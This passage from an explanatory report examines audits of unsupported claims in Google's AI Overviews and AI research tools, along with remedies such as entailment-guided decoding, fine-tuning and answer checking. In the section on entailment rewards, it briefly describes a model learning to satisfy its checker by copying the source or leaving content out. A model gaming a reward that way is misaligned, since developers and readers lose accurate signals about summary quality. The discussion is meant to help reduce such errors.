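The 11% of claims that were unsupported weren't spread evenly across overviews. The median overview had 93% of its claims supported, while a small number of overviews were mostly unsupported. Readers can't tell from an overview's appearance which kind they have.

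### The Oumi analysis

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions for testing language models. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The Star also reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the cited pages rose from 37% to 56%.

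*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, also gives those last two percentages, but as shares of all answers in a comparison of 158 questions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. With so few questions, the real increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percentage points. Support probably did get worse on these questions, but the exact size of the change is not reliable.

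Oumi had far more data for Gemini 3 alone. It could assess 1,609 answers.

| Gemini 3 answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

By this count, 57% of the correct answers lacked full support, so the newspaper's 56% is about right for the newer model.

Some unsupported answers came from misreading the right page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The page presumably mentions both rivers, and the overview put the wrong one in the west, so this is a location error like those in the bakery summary.

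In Oumi's data, about a third of the claims in correct answers were unsupported, compared with roughly half of those in incorrect answers. Agnoli and colleagues found no connection between accuracy and support for health questions, but their accuracy score mostly measured missing content.

Answers became more accurate but less well supported, possibly because Gemini 3 learned more facts in training and relies less on the pages it cites. That would produce true statements that those pages don't support. Oumi's figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't track where the model got its statements.

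### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions aren't what people search for.

Wrong answers in the key would affect the accuracy figures. Google prefers a corrected version of the test with about a quarter of the questions, but Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on both versions. Errors in the key matter little for the support figures, because they don't change whether a page backs a claim.

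The objection that the questions are unusual is stronger and applies to both scores. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Pages that answer such questions may be hard to find, which would make a model more likely to rely on memory than in an ordinary search.

Oumi's method raises further doubts that Adriance didn't mention in the published statement. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a specific passage on a page, which the browser highlights. Oumi compared the overviews only with these passages and the pages' titles and addresses. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the claim counted as unsupported. Webb concedes that Google's model may have read more than the highlighted passages. Oumi also excluded every answer that had any other kind of link, which is one reason so few of the 4,326 searches remain.

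Its checker, HallOumi++, seems to have done well in a hand check, but the check covered only 25 correct overviews. HallOumi++ can also label a claim as "inferred", "embellishment" or "common knowledge". The published results combine these labels, so they don't show how much of the missing support was over-inference.

### How 11% and 56% can both be right

Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of claims. Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, and one unsupported claim is enough to put an answer in it. Counting both audits both ways removes most of the apparent conflict:

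| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 13 | 3 |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one | 58% | 57% (correct answers only) |

The two figures for whole answers are nearly identical, partly by coincidence. More than half of all answers can contain an error whether they are long with a few unsupported claims or short with many.

The audits' claim-level results still differ by a factor of three. Xu and colleagues read whole pages, while Oumi read fragments, and they accepted some inferences that Oumi's checker may have rejected. Their searches were also easier. A page about last night's match will normally contain the score, while the answer to a SimpleQA question may be in one sentence of an obscure document. None of these audits shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

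### A stricter test on health questions

In Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches, health claims had the best support of any subject, at 94.8%, though they came from only 74 overviews. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues used an older public version of HallOumi to check 12,175 statements in health overviews and found support for only 47.1%.

That checker was too strict. Two people judged 100 of the statements and considered 67 supported, but HallOumi recognised only 51 of those. After correcting for its mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of all the statements had support. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could be anywhere between 45% and 69%, which is still far below 94.8%.

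Longer and harder questions may explain part of the gap, since the questions came from a benchmark of realistic conversations about health, but the methods probably account for more of it. The rate was still only 49.9% for single questions of 44 words or fewer, and 52.2% for the questions the researchers classed as least complex.

Agnoli and colleagues accepted as evidence for a statement only the pages that Google had attached to it, so they counted a misplaced link as missing support, while Xu and colleagues did not.

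The audits also checked different sentences. Xu and colleagues had their splitter skip advice and instructions, which make up much of an answer about health. Agnoli and colleagues counted the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head as an unsupported statement, but Xu and colleagues' audit would have excluded it.

The newer audit was more lenient in one respect. It treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and accepted it if at least half of its factual sentences had support, so a bullet point with one supported sentence and one invented sentence would pass.

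These figures leave out statements without a link. About 21% of the overviews' content was factual statements with no citation, and 9.4% of the overviews cited nothing. That second figure was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies. Overviews without sources scored about as well on the physicians' criteria as those with sources. This might mean that the model often relies on knowledge from its training whether or not it cites sources, although it could have learned the same facts from the same websites.

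### Research agents

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested nine search and research products on 303 questions. Some were loaded questions on matters of public debate, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers split each answer into statements, discarded those that didn't help to answer the question, and compared the rest with every page the product listed. Two of their eight measures bear on support:

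unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed page supports / all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose page supports the statement / all citations

The paper's example has six relevant statements, one of which no page supports, and seven citations, four of which are accurate. It therefore scores 1/6 for unsupported statements and 4/7 for citation accuracy.

The results for August 2025 vary enormously:

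| Product | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

For three ordinary AI search engines, between 23% and 47% of relevant statements were unsupported.

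The highest figures are hard to believe. If no page supported 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements, nearly all of its many accurate citations must have been attached to statements the researchers discarded as irrelevant. That is possible, but an error in the pipeline seems at least as likely. The paper's text also lists Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, which doesn't match the table. Most of the rates are far above the 10–15% that Zhan and colleagues found for commercial agents.

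The judge, GPT-5, was another weak point. It made about 80,000 comparisons between statements and pages, but in a sample of 100, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also couldn't read about 15% of the pages, so they may have missed support for some statements. Their results are decent evidence that products differed a lot in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how often any one product went wrong.

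### Journalists as checkers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used human raters instead of a program. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

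They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is 18%.

The category of sourcing problems includes claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and claims about sources that nobody can verify, so not every sourcing problem is over-inference. These problems can occur together. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme as if it were serious, changed the wording of a quotation from it, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

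The journalists also looked for "editorialization", in which an assistant adds words that imply an opinion the source doesn't express. The other audits would mostly miss this form of over-inference because their splitters extract factual claims.

Apart from sourcing problems, the assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or had many participants. Significant problems appeared in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When a story keeps changing, a model has more dates and figures to mix up, and older pages that were accurate when published may be out of date.

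The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their material. They also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which most people don't do. The assistants have also changed since the study. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

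### Do readers open the cited pages?

Readers seem to rarely check AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center for this, but there is better evidence on the related question of whether overviews reduce visits to websites in general.

Xu and colleagues report that in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026), overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied. PPC Land gives slightly higher figures, 39.8% and 34.5%, for a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, which is probably a different version of the same study.

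Marketing firms report larger drops in clicks, but they compare searches with and without overviews. Google tends to show overviews for questions it can answer directly, and people might have clicked less on those results even without an overview. The experiment avoids this problem, so its smaller figures are more trustworthy.

In its defence, Google says that people who click from an overview are more valuable visitors and stay longer. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that they are checking the overview's claims, since someone may open a page to buy a tent or read the rest of a recipe.

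Trust may be one reason people don't check. According to separate BBC research that the EBU quotes, just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 do.

Unsupported claims also take more work to check, because a reader has to go through every cited page to find that none backs the claim, rather than stopping at the first one that does.

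## What reduces these errors, and what does it cost?

Few readers check an AI Overview against its sources, so preventing over-inference is mostly up to the people who build these systems. They can intervene at every stage, from preparing the passages to editing the finished answer. The measured gains are modest, and most remedies take extra time or lose useful content.

### Keeping dates and names with the text

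A model can't put two events in order if the passages it receives have lost their dates. The obvious remedy is to restore such details before the model starts writing. For the Port Ellery ferry, the system could send the model this:

> **Page title:** Port Ellery in 2019. **Text:** The Port Ellery ferry made its last crossing in October.
>
> **Page title:** Harbour fees rise. **Published:** 2023. **Text:** Port Ellery's new harbour owner raised mooring fees in September.

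Leung and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of labels. Their system lost context much less often after they changed how it split documents and gave the model more passages, but they didn't add dates, so this is only indirect evidence for labels. Labels also don't always work. Some of the models that Chiang and Lee tested confused people who shared a name, even though the page titles distinguished them.

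A 20-word label on a 200-word passage gives the model only 10% more to read. The bigger risk is that the label can mislead the model. If a 2023 article mentions a ferry that stopped running in 2019, a label with the article's date may lead the model to write that the last crossing was in 2023.

Google's system may need this remedy too. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes new Google documentation that describes giving the model snippets from search results as the basis for an overview. Outsiders can't tell whether the snippets come with dates and names.

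### Instructions and quotations

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only the supplied text. Vectara's prompt does this, but Vectara's detector still flagged one in 30 of the best model's summaries. When Kochelka and colleagues told models to treat the input as authoritative, the faithfulness ratings barely changed. These results don't prove that instructions are useless, because Vectara published no comparison without the instruction and the large models in Kochelka's study were already near the top of the scale. A strict instruction, taken literally, also stops the model from adding helpful context, such as the first name and office of "Mr Juncker".

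A model can also copy out the relevant sentences and then summarise only those. Models do the copying step well, since Sun and colleagues found that stored knowledge hardly interfered with it. An ordinary program can then check the quotations by searching for them in the source.

But the model still has to turn the quotations into a summary, and it can add "which led to" as easily as before. A quotation can also be separated from its date, just as a passage can. The strategies Yuan and Zhang tried with GPT-4.1 included extracting important sentences first, and most of the strategies produced less faithful summaries than a plain request did. Quoting first is therefore useful mainly because it makes part of the work easy to check.

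### Giving the source more weight

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses each word. The model calculates the probability of every possible next word twice, with and without the source. The method then favours words that the source made more likely:

weight of *y* = P(*y* | *c*, *S*) × (P(*y* | *c*, *S*) / P(*y* | *c*))^*α*

Here *y* is a possible next word, *S* is the source, and *c* is the request plus the summary so far. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities. *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and setting it to zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cao and colleagues compared the same two probabilities to judge whether an added detail was true.

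Suppose a model has written "The firm opened a plant in" and the only possible next words are "Leeds" and "March". The table gives the probability of "Leeds" in two invented cases, with *α* set to 1.

| | Without the article | With the article | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model associates the firm with Leeds | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| The model has never come across the firm | 20% | 60% | 90% |

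In the first case, the model relied on its memory, so the adjustment makes the error less likely. In the second, "Leeds" became more likely because the article mentions it as the firm's base, so the adjustment makes the error more likely still. Context-aware decoding should therefore reduce errors that come from facts remembered from training, but it could encourage relation errors, which use words from the source.

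In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 2,500 articles from the BBC collection and 2,500 from CNN and the Daily Mail. The share of summary sentences that a version of MiniCheck classified as supported rose from 66.7% to 70.1% for the BBC articles and from 71.7% to 75.5% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Summarizing a BBC article took 13.3 seconds instead of 1.7. Calculating two sets of probabilities should only roughly double the work, so a better implementation would probably be faster.

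### Checking a sentence before it is finished

Harary and colleagues also built a checker that judges a summary word by word as the model writes it. Most checkers are built for whole sentences, so the team first had to define when a source supports an unfinished one. They decided that a source supports the beginning of a text if some sensible ending would make the whole text follow from the source. "The firm opened a plant in" passes, because "March" could come next. "The firm opened a plant in March, which led it to" should fail, because the bakery story doesn't mention anything the plant led to.

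The researchers trained the checker on the beginnings of summaries with known errors. Everything before the first error counted as supported, and everything that included the error counted as unsupported. While another model writes, the checker estimates the probability *p* that the source entails the text with each likely next word added. If *p* is below 0.5, the method adds this penalty to the word's score:

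*λ* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logarithm is negative here, so the word becomes less likely. When the strength *λ* is 1 and *p* is 0.1, its probability relative to that of a word that passes falls to a ninth. In the paper's example, a model writing about a former goalkeeper favours the name "Jeremy", which the article doesn't support, but the penalty makes it choose the correct name, "Nicky".

These were the shares of supported sentences for three sizes of Llama:

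| Parameters | BBC, before | BBC, after | CNN/Daily Mail, before | CNN/Daily Mail, after | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 2.8–2.9 times as long |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 1.6–1.8 times |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 1.4 times |

In every case, the share of unsupported sentences fell by 24–30%. One small checker helped improve the score given by another, so the two might share some mistakes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the summaries also rose, but for the largest model on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the average increased only from 3.87 to 3.90.

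With this checker, the three-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the ordinary eight-billion-parameter model on the BBC articles (82.4% against 81.5%) but lower on the others (85.8% against 87.9%), although the paper's abstract describes the smaller model as matching the larger one.

An older method, "lookahead", finishes the whole summary for each possible next word and then checks the result. It can penalise a good beginning because of an error in the guessed ending. It is also slow, taking 114 seconds per BBC summary with the smallest model. The gain was about half as large.

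Checking beginnings has drawbacks besides the delay. It requires the model's word probabilities, so Google could use it on Gemini, but a company that rents a closed model generally can't. The BBC summaries also became slightly less similar to the journalists' introductions. Harary and colleagues find this unsurprising, since those introductions contain details that the articles lack. The method may therefore have removed a little of the background that a journalist would include.

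### Training on marked mistakes

Developers can also train a model to avoid errors. In the experiment with doctors' summaries, training on examples without unsupported statements reduced additions. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn more when its training also includes examples of errors.

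They collected about 112,000 summaries by four small models, and GPT-4o marked the words that were inconsistent with the source. They then compared three ways of using these marks:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses normal training on the marked words, so the model learns to make them less likely. For a marked word with probability *p*, the quantity that training tries to reduce is *ε* × log *p*, where *ε* is the weight given to bad examples.
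- **Unlikelihood training** raises the probability of writing anything except the marked word. The quantity to reduce is −*ε* × log(1 − *p*).
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

Gradient ascent worked only with a weight of about 0.01, and larger weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked with a weight of 0.7. The difference may come from their formulas. Gradient ascent keeps lowering a word's probability *p* even when the model already rarely uses the word, because log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. Unlikelihood training has less effect on a word as it becomes rare.

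GPT-4o graded how consistent summaries of written chats were with their sources, on a scale up to 5:

| Model | Faithful examples only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Training on the marked errors helped in all but one case. The gains were much smaller than the difference between the models. Even without the marked errors, the larger Llama scored 0.54 points higher than the smaller one. A buyer who can afford a larger model may gain more from it than from any of this training.

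One published example shows the risk of relying on the averages. In the chat to be summarized, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday, so she asks Robert to pick up some balloons, and he tells her to text him the shop's address. After unlikelihood training, a model correctly wrote that Robert had asked for the address. After task vector negation, it added two claims that aren't in the chat, saying that Pam also wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning and that she had given Robert the address.

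GPT-4o both marked the errors for training and graded the results, and nobody validated its marks. If GPT-4o tends to accept plausible additions, the models may have learned to keep them. AlignScore, a separate measure, also improved, which is some reassurance, but a third, BARTScore, mostly got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that BARTScore doesn't suit this kind of training because it is based on word probabilities, which the training deliberately changes.

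### Rewards for entailment

Another kind of training uses an entailment model to estimate how well the source supports each summary, then makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Harary and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Roit and colleagues that gives this score as a reward only after the last word. One invented place can therefore lower the score of an otherwise accurate summary without showing which word was wrong. A checker for unfinished sentences could reward each word separately, but Harary's team leaves that to future work.

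The main danger is that a model learns to satisfy the checker. The easiest ways to do so are to copy, because a source always entails its own sentences, and to leave most of the story out. Developers usually limit such shortcuts by subtracting a penalty when the model strays too far from its original behaviour:

reward = *E*(*D*, *s*) − *β* × log(*P*_new(*s*) / *P*_old(*s*))

*E*(*D*, *s*) is the checker's estimate that document *D* entails summary *s*. The two probabilities are how likely the model was to write *s* after and before the training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

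Training a model with rewards from a checker doesn't reduce errors that the checker can't detect. If the checker looks up one event at a time, the rewards wouldn't discourage the model from putting events in the wrong order, yet the model's scores would keep improving. Developers would need human raters or a quite different checker to find out whether the summaries had improved.

### Checking the finished answer

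A system can also split its finished answer into claims, check each one, and then delete, soften or rewrite those that fail. It has to include details that nobody asked for in these checks. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

Deleting flagged claims is simple, but it also removes supported ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 110 of them unsupported, deleting everything GauntletScore flagged would remove 85 unsupported claims and 161 supported ones. The unsupported share would fall from 11% to 3.3%, but the summary would also lose 18% of its supported claims. An overview with 13 claims, the average in Xu and colleagues' audit, would lose about one unsupported claim and two supported ones.

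Rewriting can keep a summary's accurate content, but the rewriting model may add new errors, so the result needs another check. Some systems, such as RARR from 2023, can also look for further evidence. This suits a search answer, which can cite the new page, but not a summary of a single document. Huang and colleagues object to such repairs because the extra steps take more computing power and make users wait longer. A search product must either hold back its answer until the check is finished or correct sentences that people may already have read.

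An invented causal link between two events is often easy to repair, because the summary usually reports the events correctly. The table shows this for a sentence about the bakery.

| Version | Treatment of the cause |
|---|---|
| The firm opened a plant in March, which led it to cut 200 jobs in April. | Invented |
| The firm opened a plant in March. It cut 200 jobs in April. | Removed |
| The firm opened a plant in March and cut 200 jobs in April. The two may be connected, but that is an inference, and the article gives no reason for the cuts. | Marked as an inference |

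Changing "led" to "may have led" wouldn't be enough, because readers would assume the article had raised the possibility. "After opening a plant, the firm cut 200 jobs" also hints at a cause. Even two separate sentences can hint at one, since people expect neighbouring facts to be related. The third version avoids this but is more than twice as long as the second, and a strict checker might still reject it because the article doesn't suggest a connection. The third version is most useful when readers are bound to wonder about the reason.

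### What Google does, and what outsiders can verify

Several of Google's published measures affect which questions get an overview and which pages it uses. These measures can keep a joke out of an answer, but they don't stop a model from misreading an accurate page. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from May 2024, lists some of the changes made after the product's first weeks, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on the use of satire and of misleading advice from users. Google already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

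Google also aims to show an overview only when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", so fewer searches get one. Only about 14% of the searches in Xu and colleagues' audit produced an overview, but that figure doesn't show how often Google withheld one for lack of confidence, because Google also leaves overviews out when it expects them to add little.

Google has since published a document specifically about checking, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. According to Schwartz, it covers checks before a response appears, continuing evaluation, and ways for website owners to report problems. In the document, Google calls linking to supporting pages "corroboration". Tech Policy Press' *What Does It Take to Moderate AI Overviews* reports that Google has also contracted human raters to verify the accuracy and grounding of answers to routine queries.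 Because Google has billions of users, the raters can check only a sample of answers.

Outsiders can compare an overview with its links, but they can't see the drafts that Google's checks changed or blocked, so they can't tell how much the checks help. The 11% rate of unsupported claims in Xu and colleagues' audit is what remained after any checks Google was running in spring 2026. Google announced a new Gemini model for Search in November 2026, so the audits describe an earlier system.

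When Google chooses which supporting pages to show, it also considers layout and variety, so some claims may come from a page that it used but didn't display. An audit would count those claims as unsupported, and readers would have no way to verify them. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that "AI responses may include mistakes". A general warning like this is easy to add, but it doesn't help readers decide which sentence to check.

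In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected that an outside audit by Oumi "uses one AI to grade another". The concern is reasonable, given how often AI checkers err. But Google's own FACTS benchmark also uses AI judges, and only a program could check every overview before it appears. Google could address much of this doubt by publishing how many claims its checks remove and how often human raters agree with those decisions.
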